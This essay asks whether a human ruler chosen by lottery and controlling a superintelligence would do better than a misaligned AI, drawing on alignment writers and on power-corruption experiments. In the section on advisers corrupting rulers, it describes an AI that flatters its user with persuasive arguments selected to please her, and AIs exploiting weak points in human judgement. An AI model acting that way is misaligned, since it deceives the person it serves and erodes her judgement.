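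A sincere moraliser may be more dangerous to dissenters than a selfish ruler. A selfish ruler with secure control has no reason to care what a heretic believes, because the heretic is no threat and takes up little room. A moraliser objects to the heresy itself, and owning more stars wouldn't change that. A superintelligence would also make enforcement easy. Past rulers could not watch every bedroom or listen to every prayer, so people could often obey in public and live as they liked at home.

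A commenter on Wei Dai's *Managing risks while trying to do good* argued that people often explain political horrors as good intentions gone wrong or corruption by power, and overlook cases in which someone tried to do what they saw as good and succeeded. A ruler who sincerely believes that heretics deserve eternal torture would consider torturing them a good outcome. Dai replied that such values may largely be a product of status games rather than what people truly value, but did not want to rely on this. The commenter pointed to people who wrote at length in private diaries about whether they themselves deserved hell, which would be a strange way to impress others. Even if Dai is right, a ruler who acts at once will act on the values they already have.

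A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* likewise considers fanatics more dangerous than "pure conquerors", who have no motive to make anyone suffer forever and would be open to compromise. The essay defines fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. It estimates that 500 million to a billion people, roughly 6–12% of humanity, fit this description. The estimate is very rough because it relies mostly on surveys about support for violence and because no clear line separates a fanatic from a merely stubborn believer.

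Conviction can protect people too. Most religions forbid murder and require charity, so a devout ruler may feed strangers whom a selfish one would forget. A ruler convinced that everyone should choose their own way of life would be safer than one with no convictions. And people who share the ruler's faith might think their world is close to perfect.

### Would a vain ruler remake people?

Byrnes thinks the desire for prestige explains less of human behaviour than some of his colleagues suppose, but he accepts that it is sometimes a very important motive. In his dialogue between an imaginary pessimist and optimist, the pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them into "adoring fans", then modify their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human can today. The wish for approval encourages good behaviour among people because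 others can catch and shame a cheat, but nobody could do that to a superintelligence.

The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. Someone may behave well because of how Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would see them, and they cannot brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. Such a person is motivated by pride in having certain virtues. Byrnes concludes that motives like this can withstand extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic".

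The argument is weaker for a human who commands a superintelligence. Byrnes's imagined AI wants admiration above all, while an ordinary person also wants other things, including to be a decent human being. Most people would find it hard to enjoy love that they knew they had engineered in others. They also tend to want admiration from people they respect, and it is hard to respect someone whose opinions you have dictated. Finally, one person can take in only a little applause, whereas an AI that valued every fan equally would keep making more of them.

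But a ruler could get much the same result without deciding to brainwash anyone. Suppose the ruler learns that they are unpopular in one country and tells the superintelligence to do something about it. It adjusts the news, the schools and the advice people receive until the ruler is popular there. The ruler never asks how this happened and believes the popularity is deserved. So Byrnes's argument does apply to a person who mainly wants to feel admired. It is much weaker for someone who wants to deserve admiration, and most people want some of both.

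The remade subjects might be very happy, and anyone who counts only happiness would think a galaxy of happy fans far better than a galaxy of paperclips. But if overwriting a person's loves and opinions destroys that person, the people now alive would be dead, just as they would be if an AI had turned the galaxy into paperclips.

### Wanting more than everyone else

The wish to stand above others can turn their prosperity into something the ruler dislikes. In the earlier model, the ruler's own satisfaction depended on s, the number of stars they kept out of a total of R. Suppose it depends instead on the ratio of the ruler's stars to everyone else's. With a weight of w on other people's welfare, the ruler now maximises

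(1 − w) ln(s/(R − s)) + w ln(R − s).

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this is the same as

(1 − w) ln(s) + (2w − 1) ln(R − s).

When w is below one half, 2w − 1 is negative, and every star the ruler gives away lowers both terms, so the ruler leaves others nothing. (Strictly, there is no best choice, since the total grows without limit as R − s approaches zero.) In the original model, a weight of 0.001 was enough for enormous gifts, but here even a ruler with w = 0.49 gives away nothing. When w is above one half, other people receive a share of (2w − 1)/w, which is a third of the stars when w is 0.6.

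Few people care only about rank, so we can model the ruler's own satisfaction as ln(s) − r ln(R − s), where r measures how much they mind other people's wealth. Setting r to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the pure rank-seeker. Others receive something only if w is greater than r(1 − w). A ruler with slight goodwill, such as w = 0.001, would therefore give them something only if r is below about 0.001.

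The formula overstates the danger in some ways. A ruler who enjoys being richer than other people needs them alive, and so would more likely keep them poor than let them starve. People also usually compare themselves with colleagues, neighbours and siblings, and may not care whether a stranger on another continent is rich. A ruler who already controls everything might feel there is nobody left to compete with.

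A ruler who only wants to come first could keep a thousandth of the stars, divide the rest equally among 8 billion people and still own eight million times as much as anyone else. Symbols of rank, such as titles, statues and the best seat at every ceremony, would require even less. Neither would satisfy a ruler who wants the gap to be as wide as possible.

A grand title is worth little if everyone laughs at it, so the ruler would have a reason to punish mockery and make people attend ceremonies. Symbolic rank would leave people their wealth but might take away some of their freedom, so it supports the comparative claim more strongly than the acceptability claim.

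### Could people live apart?

If resources were abundant, people might be able to escape a ruler's faults by moving away. Another commenter on *Managing risks while trying to do good* suggested an archipelago of communities, with boundaries that limit how far anyone can impose their aims on others. If everyone had millions of stars, each nation, faith or group of friends could have its own worlds and laws.

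Letting people leave would suit a parochial ruler, who has no wish to interfere with people they don't care about. A vain ruler might agree as long as enough admirers stayed, but could take a mass departure as an insult.

Distance protects people much less from a ruler with fanatical convictions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* borrows the idea that some values are "resource-compatible", meaning that one arrangement can satisfy both sides. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could share a society that has plenty of each. But Nazi ideology required the elimination of all Jews, so no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, however far apart they lived. The essay also describes fanatics as "fussy" because they consider most ways of living immoral. A fanatical ruler would object to a colony they considered sinful, whatever galaxy it was in, and might regard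 compromise itself as a betrayal.

Many people with strong convictions don't insist that other countries follow them. Silver and colleagues asked respondents about their own country's laws, and a Turkish Muslim who wants the Quran to shape Turkish law may not mind what Brazilians do. But a randomly chosen ruler would govern Brazil too. Someone who feels no duty to stop sin abroad today might begin to feel one if they could stop it with a single order.

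Abundance would not necessarily make people more relaxed about their differences. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Althaus agreed that competition for status could become more common as scarcity declines. He also thought more of the remaining disagreements would be about ultimate values once nobody had to argue about jobs or prices.

Living apart would also protect communities better than it would protect the individuals inside them. A strict sect with its own star could punish its heretics, and children born there would not have chosen to join. Both groups would need a right to leave that the sect could not take away. Only the ruler could enforce that right, and a ruler who shared the sect's beliefs might see no reason to do so.

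## Would reflection improve the ruler's values?

A ruler who begins as a bigot or a zealot may change. With a superintelligence as adviser, the ruler could learn any fact, hear the best case for every moral view and live long enough to think it all through. Optimists hope that most people would end up wanting roughly the same things after such reflection, so it would hardly matter who was chosen by lottery to rule.

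Arbital has two examples of how reflection might soften a person. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone else wants to outlaw green shoes and believes their motives are good. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they might find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and change their mind. Both people already have kinder values, and they follow those values once they understand more. It is less clear that everyone has such values.

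### Extrapolating a single person

Bensinger has predicted that extrapolating his own brain would give the same final answers as extrapolating everyone's. One reason is that his reflected self would probably want to take everybody else's wishes into account, and a superintelligence could do that. Soares likewise expects little or no difference in his own case, because he cares about fairness and about people choosing their own future instead of having a dictator impose one.

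A commenter objected that Soares was describing the values he already has, and that if he could state the answer now, he wouldn't need to extrapolate. That goes a little too far, since people can often guess roughly what they will conclude. But both men already want to hand the decision to everyone, and few people chosen at random would want that.

LessWrong users argued long ago about whether an AI should follow what a small group would want after reflection, rather than what all humanity would want. One proposed using only the team that builds the AI, or even one person. This user argued that the result would still respect everybody, because people care what happens to humanity, and thought it would be safer than trying to reconcile billions of conflicting minds. Another user saw a contradiction, because leaving humanity out would add little safety if the team's reflected wishes matched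 humanity's. Anyone who thinks it would be safer must expect humanity's reflected wishes to contain something repugnant that the team's do not. That concern applies to a random ruler, who would come from humanity at large rather than from the team.

A different post suggested extrapolating the values of scientific Nobel laureates rather than those of a single person, because a single person might be a psychopath and a larger group would dilute that risk. Critics replied that the laureates stand out mainly for being clever, which extrapolation already supplies, and that nobody awards the prize for moral character. One critic thought a random sample of humankind might be better. A single ruler lacks the protection that a random sample of a thousand people would give against a psychopath's influence.

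Even one person's wishes may conflict. A participant in the older debate described a mind as a shifting coalition whose members take turns speaking for the whole, so that extrapolating one person's values raises the same problem as extrapolating a crowd's. The ruler may want to be both a loyal friend and an impartial judge, and the outcome of reflection depends on which wish takes priority.

Arbital calls it unlikely that all humans have the same moral questions built into them. Its entry on Yudkowsky's proposal discusses a "selfish bastards" problem, a case where 90% of people would still be happy to own artificial people as slaves after any reasonable extrapolation. The suggested remedy is a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who worked on the project. If the result is vetoed, the AI tries again, leaving out every extrapolated mind that would ignore other people's welfare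 if it had unchecked power. A ruler chosen by lottery would get unchecked power without being screened in this way.

### Are most humans paperclippers to each other?

In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption that human values are close enough to each other. He starts from the fragility of value, the thesis that strongly optimising a slightly wrong set of values yields a nearly worthless result. Yudkowsky defends this thesis with examples in which one value is missing. Without boredom, the future might be a single excellent experience replayed forever. Without a wish for contact with reality, people might spend eternity in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a civilisation might be busy and prosperous but have nobody in it who experiences anything.

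The general argument behind the examples is called extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary options, a slightly wrong goal mostly agrees with the right one. For instance, a healthy population scores higher than a sick one on both. But a superintelligence searches a far larger set of options, including arrangements of matter that no human has imagined. If the two goals stop agreeing among those options, the one that scores highest on the wrong goal is no better, by the standard of the right goal, than an arrangement picked at random.

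Carlsmith's main point is that nobody has set a minimum difference in values for the argument to apply. The argument was aimed at AIs, but as stated it applies to any two agents whose values differ at all. Some of his friends would accept endless repeated bliss, or life in an experience machine. If they still accepted it on reflection, they would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might settle on slightly different definitions of the best pleasure, and each would regard a universe full of the other's version as a waste.

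The natural defence of such a ruler is that human values would converge if people reflected on them. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He points to the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting an AI's reflection to go wrong. They expect its mind to be a tangle of conflicting drives, with many consistent ways to sort them out, and no experiment can refute a goal the way a failed prediction can refute a belief about physics. Both reasons apply to humans too. People's values do start closer to one another's than to an AI's, but the argument doesn't specify how close they must be to converge. Developers could also try to build AIs whose wants saturate, so the claim that selfish wants saturate doesn't favour only humans.

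Carlsmith rejects the conclusion this reasoning leads to, and he says that Yudkowsky does too. The reasoning implies that you should trust nobody but yourself with the future, and not even yourself next week, because you might read a book or fall in love in the meantime and never have quite the same values again. Carlsmith thinks that "tons of humans" would do far better than paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live. He takes the absurd conclusion as a sign that the premises need qualifying, and as a reason to think more about the balance of power and less about finding an agent with perfect values.

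His essay poses a problem for people who defend the comparative claim by arguing that value is fragile. If value is more fragile, they can be more confident that a misaligned AI would produce nothing worthwhile, but they also have less reason to expect a good future from a random human.

A simple model shows what the thesis needs in order to be true. Suppose a superintelligence scores an enormous number of possible futures, once by the ruler's values and once by yours. Let the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with the same spread and a correlation of ρ, and let zero stand for an average arrangement of matter, which is worthless to both of you. If the ruler's favourite future scores z on the ruler's scale, its expected score on yours is

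E[your score] = ρz.

If the correlation between your values and the ruler's is ρ, letting the ruler choose loses you a share 1 − ρ of the value of your own favourite future. At a correlation of 0.9 you lose a tenth of that value, and at 0.5 you lose half, no matter how hard the superintelligence searches. Slight disagreement therefore never loses you most of the value in this model. For value to be fragile, the correlation has to be high among familiar futures and fall towards zero among extreme ones. Carlsmith notes that the argument's defenders would have to say much more about when and why that happens.

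### Agreement that ends at West Oakland

In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) gives a reason to expect moral theories to diverge in unfamiliar situations. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, some ending on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor, since people built both systems around familiar cases. But with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

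These are caricatures, but they are the kind of case in which the correlation disappears. Alexander doubts that the statistical metaphor in his title is strong enough, because the person with the strongest grip still has fairly strong arms, while the utilitarian's ideal world is an abomination to the believer.

Alexander finds the same conflict within himself. His intuitions tell him to follow the Red Line and the Green Line together, so every destination past West Oakland, where the lines split, feels wrong to him. An ordinary ruler might be safer than a philosopher, because a schoolteacher who has never adopted a moral theory has no single line to follow to its end. One reader advised people to stick to what several moral systems agree is good. Another replied that this is fine advice for everyone now alive, but that someone with the power to design an afterlife has to choose one system.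 A third thought the designer could still make things like the familiar middle, "only more so". A random ruler who took that approach would get rid of hunger, disease and drudgery and then perhaps stop, which would please nearly everyone alive.

Reflection could therefore make some rulers worse by other people's standards. If the superintelligence helped the schoolteacher resolve the contradictions in her values, she might end up with a consistent theory and the power to impose it on every galaxy.

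### One destination or many?

Soares has argued that whoever builds a superintelligence should not impose their own opinions on the future. He wrote that if alignment researchers do their job properly, it shouldn't matter which of them does it, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the same point wherever it is released. A commenter replied that this is "literally false", because human values would not all converge on a single point.

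Bensinger asked whether the commenter meant, for example, a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter. He agreed that the two have completely different ideal worlds, but denied that they would still disagree after reflection. In his view, Catholicism is false and a person can keep believing it only by avoiding certain simple, true thoughts, so a Catholic who knew everything would stop being Catholic. He would also bet against hedonic utilitarianism, but with less confidence. He expected people to converge on questions such as whether it is wrong to enslave someone. He said they might never agree on chocolate or vanilla ice cream, but everyone can have the flavor they like.

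As general evidence, he also pointed out that human brains are very similar and that people's moral views have converged a good deal, even though modern life is very different from the conditions in which humans evolved.

The Catholic example gives some hope for rulers whose cruelty rests on a factual mistake. Someone who wants to punish heretics because God commands it would lose that reason on learning that there was no such command. But a Catholic would say that Bensinger had assumed what he needed to prove. Losing a faith also doesn't settle what to want instead, since people who have left the same church disagree about that.

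The commenter then said the main worry was the procedure. Even for one fixed set of people, there are many ways to extrapolate their wishes, and none is neutral. A bad method might expose the simulated people to such extreme experiences that they came to endorse something they would now hate. Bensinger thought that few arbitrary choices would affect the high-stakes questions. He compared morality to the rules of chess, which a person can be unsure of or wrong about. The commenter replied that the rules of chess exist in the world, where anyone can check them, whereas much of a person's uncertainty about values does not come from missing a fact.

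Another participant asked what we would say if humanity spent a thousand years on careful philosophy and then decided to eat babies. Nearly everyone would conclude that something had gone wrong with the philosophy, not that the philosophers were wiser than us. People evidently trust reflection only as long as it doesn't contradict certain convictions they already hold, and a ruler who was a zealot would protect his own convictions in the same way.

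Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is mostly sceptical that moral reflection would lead people to converge. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge. People also agree on goods such as health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of them, disagreements about ultimate purposes will matter more.

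The paper then considers two views about the nature of morality. On moral realism, there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants. Reflection could lead people to the same truths, but those truths might strike them as bizarre, and they might decline to act on them or even to find out about them. On antirealism there are no such truths, so only the similarity of people's starting points could lead them to agree, and the paper considers that similarity far too weak. Two people who had both become convinced hedonists would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, which the paper likens to both picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

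This argument is strongest if only an exact match in values is acceptable. A ruler who settled on slightly different values might still agree with everyone else about slavery and torture.

### Would the ruler want to reflect?

Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought a global dictator could have a good chance of working out what is valuable and achieving it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would try. Politicians today appoint advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. A ruler could likewise order the superintelligence to reflect on how best to serve the nation or the faith, and forbid it to question either.

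Many people would also ignore the results of reflection. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer consider your partner's interests more important than a stranger's. You would probably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that most people would find the idea of such reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find the person they would become unpleasantly alien. The superintelligence could try to talk the ruler through the arguments one by one, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

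The comparison with the priest is slightly unfair, because a ruler who no longer aged could spend centuries learning the lesson. Starting to reflect would also require no sacrifice, and many ordinary people enjoy a good argument. The greater danger may be that the ruler acts too early. Someone who postponed every irreversible decision for a hundred years would have time to change their mind, but a ruler chosen by lottery would not have to wait.

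Wei Dai has argued that alignment researchers generalise from themselves and from moral philosophers, and so wrongly expect most people to suspect that they are confused about morality and be eager to correct the mistake. Dai thinks most people instead use morality to gain status within their group, and treat the group's rules as obvious facts. He cites a finding that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since donors may have other reasons to give their names, and recipients in the $10,000 experiment gave about as much in private as in public.

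A commenter replied to Dai that philosophers also seek status, but in a group that happens to reward open-mindedness. The commenter thought that most people do, underneath, care about the happiness of others, though much more about some people than others. If so, a ruler with nobody left to impress might drop their group's harsher rules and still care about others. But the ruler would also have less reason to appear open-minded.

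Some people would actively resist changing their values. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus writes that malevolence and ideological fanaticism may survive even a long reflection. He finds it plausible that some religious fanatics, even after a superintelligence had shown their beliefs to be false, would consider giving up the faith the greatest possible evil and would use their AI to make reality match their beliefs.

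### Could the adviser corrupt the ruler?

A ruler who sincerely wanted to reflect would depend on the superintelligence for nearly all the facts and arguments. Dai, who wrote many of the posts listed on LessWrong's topic page *Human-AI Safety*, thinks that even an AI trying to help could damage its user's values. He compares human values to image-recognition systems, which work well on pictures like those in their training data but can mistake one object for another after a carefully chosen change too small for a person to notice. Human values may similarly give sensible answers only in a small range of familiar situations.

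Even without a hidden agenda, an AI that searched for whatever its user most wanted could end up searching for the weak points in that user's judgement. It might come up with a pastime far more addictive than any video game, or a moral argument that is wrong but almost impossible to resist. It might also give the user so much power so fast that their moral development couldn't keep up.

Intent alignment offers little protection here, because people often want to hear that they are right. Suppose the retired bus driver who banned political parties asks her superintelligence whether the ban was a mistake. It knows she would like to hear no, and it can defend the ban better than any human could. She finds the defence convincing, as anyone would. After a few hundred such conversations, she is much more certain than before and believes she has reflected deeply. To avoid this, she would have to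 want the truth more than comfort, and the AI would have to recognise that.

One researcher replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly as well as rely on quick intuitions, so they may notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases in which human persuaders overcame both intuition and reasoning, and a superintelligence would be far more persuasive.

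Another participant wondered what it would mean for someone's values to be corrupted if those values are the standard of right and wrong. One workable test is whether the person would have objected beforehand if they had known how the change would happen. The bus driver would presumably object if she learned that her adviser had picked its arguments to please her. But the test wouldn't protect a ruler who doesn't mind being flattered.

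Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation by other people's AIs. An attacker can easily check whether the target has changed their mind, while a defender has trouble telling manipulation from useful information. A ruler with secure sole control would avoid most of this danger, but would also have no rivals who might point out that the adviser was wrong.

The ruler could try to guard against tricks by repeating the reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, with different starting points and methods. If nearly all of them reached the same answer, that answer would be unlikely to depend on one clever argument. If they reached many different answers, the ruler would have to pick one, and would probably pick the one that appealed most to their present values. The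 check would also fail if a bias in the superintelligence skewed every run the same way.

### How narrow is the target?

Even if reflection improved the ruler's values, they might still fall well short of the best. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that only a narrow range of futures is "mostly great", meaning worth at least half as much as the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They describe a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with no war and little suffering among animals or digital minds. On many moral views, even this would miss most of the possible value. It might be too small, since even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would use only one of some 20 billion reachable galaxies.

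To show how one flaw can spoil a future, the authors treat its value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth only 0.05, although its average score is 0.81. If there are five factors and each is an independent random number, the expected value is

(1/2)^5 = 1/32 ≈ 0.03,

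and three futures in four are worth less than about 0.034.

Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too pessimistic for a ruler who reflects, because a person who thinks carefully about freedom is likely to think carefully about happiness as well. In the extreme case, where all five factors share one random score u, the expected value of u^5 is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is more than five times the estimate under independence, but still well below one half.

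In another respect, the model is too optimistic. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing, even though such futures are easy to imagine. This omission matters a great deal for a randomly chosen ruler, because the lottery might pick someone who would create a hell.

A low fraction can also give the wrong impression. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the pain removed might score no higher. People in such a future could have every reason to be glad of it, and many would call it acceptable. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles, so if a future is worth less than half as much as the best one, we should give it up for a 60% chance of the best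 and a 40% chance of extinction. Few people would gamble a common-sense utopia on those terms, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of its potential, up from less than 1% a few years earlier. That estimate covers every way humanity might survive. A randomly chosen ruler would probably do worse, because MacAskill places most of his hope in bargaining between people with different values. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to the right moral view and act on it. If many people held power, this minority might trade its claims in the Milky Way for distant galaxies that most others don't care about, and use those galaxies extremely well. If one person were picked at random to rule, there would be a one in a thousand chance of picking someone from the minority, and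 otherwise the minority would have nothing to trade. An advantage of having a single ruler is that nobody could extort concessions by threatening to do something terrible, which MacAskill considers a serious danger when many groups bargain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse question the common assumption that, on reflection, humans would converge with one another while AIs and aliens would not. They find it more plausible either that almost nobody would converge or that many humans, aliens and AIs all would. If convergence is that broad, a misaligned AI might also reach good values through reflection, and a human ruler would have less of an advantage over it. If there is almost no convergence, a human who reflected and then optimised the universe might leave little that anyone else values. In both cases, the argument for preferring the human would depend less on reflection and more on the ordinary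 kindness the ruler had from the start.

How much that kindness is worth again depends on the scale used to measure it. The commenter who disagreed with Dai about status proposed that, as a minimum for a reasonable arrangement among many people, an AI build each person a private utopia. The commenter greatly preferred this to paperclips, even if some of the utopias were unpleasant. Dai guessed that such a future is about midway between paperclips and the best possible outcome on a logarithmic scale, which makes it almost indistinguishable from paperclips on an ordinary scale. He has also said that part of him fears many futures in which people solve alignment more than one in which a paperclip maximiser wipes out all life. He later explained that he meant the selfish part of him and the part that cares most about preventing suffering, since a paperclip maximiser would not keep anyone alive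 to be hurt.

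## Would absolute power change an ordinary person?

The ruler would need time to reflect and would hold absolute power throughout. If power damages people, the ruler may be a worse person after reflecting than when they won the lottery. The LessWrong commenter who expected one random person with near-infinite power to do well saw little danger of this. The commenter thought that pursuing power, rather than having it, corrupts people, and that an ordinary person who simply received it would gradually come to care more about others.

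There are three common explanations for why so many rulers have been bad. Power may make decent people selfish or cruel. It may reveal what people were already like, as when someone who always wanted to humiliate others finally gets the chance. Or ruthless people may be more likely to gain power because they try harder to get it. Choosing a ruler by lottery would remove this third effect, but power could still change a schoolteacher drawn by lot, or reveal faults that were already there.

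The comparative claim depends partly on how few people would create a hell. If power changes people, the relevant number is how many would do so after centuries in charge, which may be higher than on the first day.

### An evolved taste for power

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation for why power corrupts, which LessWrong users later discussed in *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt?*. Among our ancestors, a chief who used his position to take more wives and give his children more meat would have left more descendants. But nobody would have supported a man who announced that plan, and people are imperfect liars. A man who sincerely believed that the current chiefs were corrupt, and that he would rule for everyone's good, would have been more convincing. If he then enjoyed power more than he expected, he would have abused it and left many children without having planned to.

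On this account, young revolutionaries are sincere, but they don't know how much they will enjoy power, or how natural it will seem that they deserve some reward for their trouble. A lottery winner's good intentions would therefore be weak evidence of how they would later rule.

Yudkowsky thinks people can overcome the tendency to be corrupted by power. While drafting a reply to an unfair newspaper article about him, he realised that he was free to tell only his own side, with nobody to correct him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, which faded after a few minutes because he recognised what it was. He thinks that anyone who has resisted the temptation should still look for ways to avoid having such power, and he did not conclude from the experience that he could be trusted with it unchecked.

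The theory has some weaknesses. Hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian, so few of our ancestors may have had much power to abuse. It also predicts the wrong vices for some of the worst rulers. Hitler and Stalin could have had almost any indulgence, but they put most of their effort into gaining more power and hurting supposed enemies. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought petty officials were better evidence than tyrants, because they fight much less hard for their positions and yet often act capriciously. The same reader admitted that the officials might be bored or resent the rules they have to enforce.

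### Leaders who divide money

Experimenters can rule out selection by appointing leaders at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers in the same room and made a single decision about everyone's pay. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Leaders could make the split more equal, or take 50 extra points at a total cost of 60 to their followers. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take 150 extra points at a total cost of 180. The researchers treated both having more followers and having the fourth option as having more power.

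In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders who took extra points at their followers' expense. The figures for the original experiment are estimates from a statistical model.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
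|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The replication only partly succeeded. More options again led to more selfish choices, but more followers did not. Leaders with three followers did score lower on a test of principled moral reasoning, which they took after learning their role but before dividing the money. Giurge and colleagues had excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. When they included them, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are.

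Even the original result doesn't show that power changed anyone. The fourth option offered three times as much extra money as the third. Suppose a leader feels a fixed amount of guilt about taking points from others, equivalent to losing 100 points. This leader would turn down 50 points but accept 150, without any change in character. Also, three followers share the loss of 60 points, so each loses only 20. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have been more willing to take the money because it did less harm to each person.

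In their second experiment, 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default split, 16% the more equal one and 3% the selfish one, and the researchers told everyone these results. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. After five decisions, 72 of them received two more followers, and five decisions later they received the 150-point option.

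Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish choice beforehand, 47% of those with low power never chose selfishly in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader in the high-power group would choose selfishly all five times rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. In the low-power group, it stayed at about 14%. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

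So people readily break standards they have just endorsed, at least for small sums. The basic selfish choice earned the leader a dollar and cost the follower $1.20. It's harder to say what the result means for someone who owns 10^20 stars. In the model that Bendahan and colleagues use, a leader goes further beyond what the norm allows as long as

l > θ(p),

where l is the gain from one more step and θ(p) is the discomfort that the step causes a leader with power p. They assume that discomfort falls as power grows. But for a ruler whose selfish wants have levelled off, the gain from taking other people's property would also be close to zero. Nobody with a spare galaxy needs a follower's dollar. The experiments are more worrying if the ruler wants something that only other people can provide, such as obedience, sex or deference, because there the gain from abusing power would remain large.

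### Does power corrupt everyone?

Power may affect people differently depending on their moral identity, which is roughly how important being a moral person is to their sense of who they are. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and the others less alert. If this is right, a lottery would sometimes pick a person whom power would improve.

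The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) describes how power can change people profoundly but also frees them to express themselves, so whether the results are good or bad may depend on the individual.

Honesty gave no protection in the Swiss experiment, which is puzzling. But honesty and moral identity are different traits, and feeling powerful is different from controlling other people's pay. A ruler would have real control, so the Swiss result seems more relevant, although no laboratory could offer anything close to a ruler's power. Bendahan and colleagues also found that power had its strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* reports no clear connection, in a large group of young adults, between testosterone and how much people shared in a similar game. That study did not vary anyone's power, so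 it doesn't directly contradict the Swiss finding, but it is a reason to be cautious about that finding.

The best support for selection comes from *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021), which reports five studies with 1,366 people. In one study, 179 working adults reported the total of five virtual dice throws and needed at least 14 to qualify for a better-paid task. The computer always produced 12, but 35% claimed to have reached 14. People with power at work lied more often, and they were also somewhat more dominant, meaning they tended to be forceful and get their own way. Once the researchers took dominance into account, the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant, but it was only a little weaker, so power may still have had some effect.

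Kim and Guinote also assigned power at random. They made about half of 141 students managers, who chose a task for an assistant and influenced the assistant's reward. The managers were slightly less inclined than the assistants to excuse rule-breaking. In another study, adults wrote about a time when they had power over somebody or a time when somebody had power over them. Which experience they wrote about made no difference to how often they lied about solving puzzles.

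Together, the experiments give some support to the commenter who blamed the pursuit of power. But managing an assistant for part of an afternoon is a very mild form of power, and writing about a memory is milder still. Random appointment did not keep leaders honest when they had real control and a strong temptation.

### Rulers who inherited power

Hereditary monarchs are the closest thing in history to rulers chosen by lottery, because most received power by accident of birth. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that kings often leave ruling to advisers, since a nation can easily supply whatever they personally want. People who fought for power rarely lose interest in ruling so easily. The observation about kings fits the idea that a random ruler might take a comfortable palace and otherwise leave people alone.

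Monarchs have varied widely in how they used their power. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who became king of Bhutan at sixteen, was unusually willing to share power with the people he regarded as his own. He later gave up much of it, let parliament remove a king by a two-thirds vote, and abdicated shortly before the country's first parliamentary elections. But during his reign, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were driven out of Bhutan.

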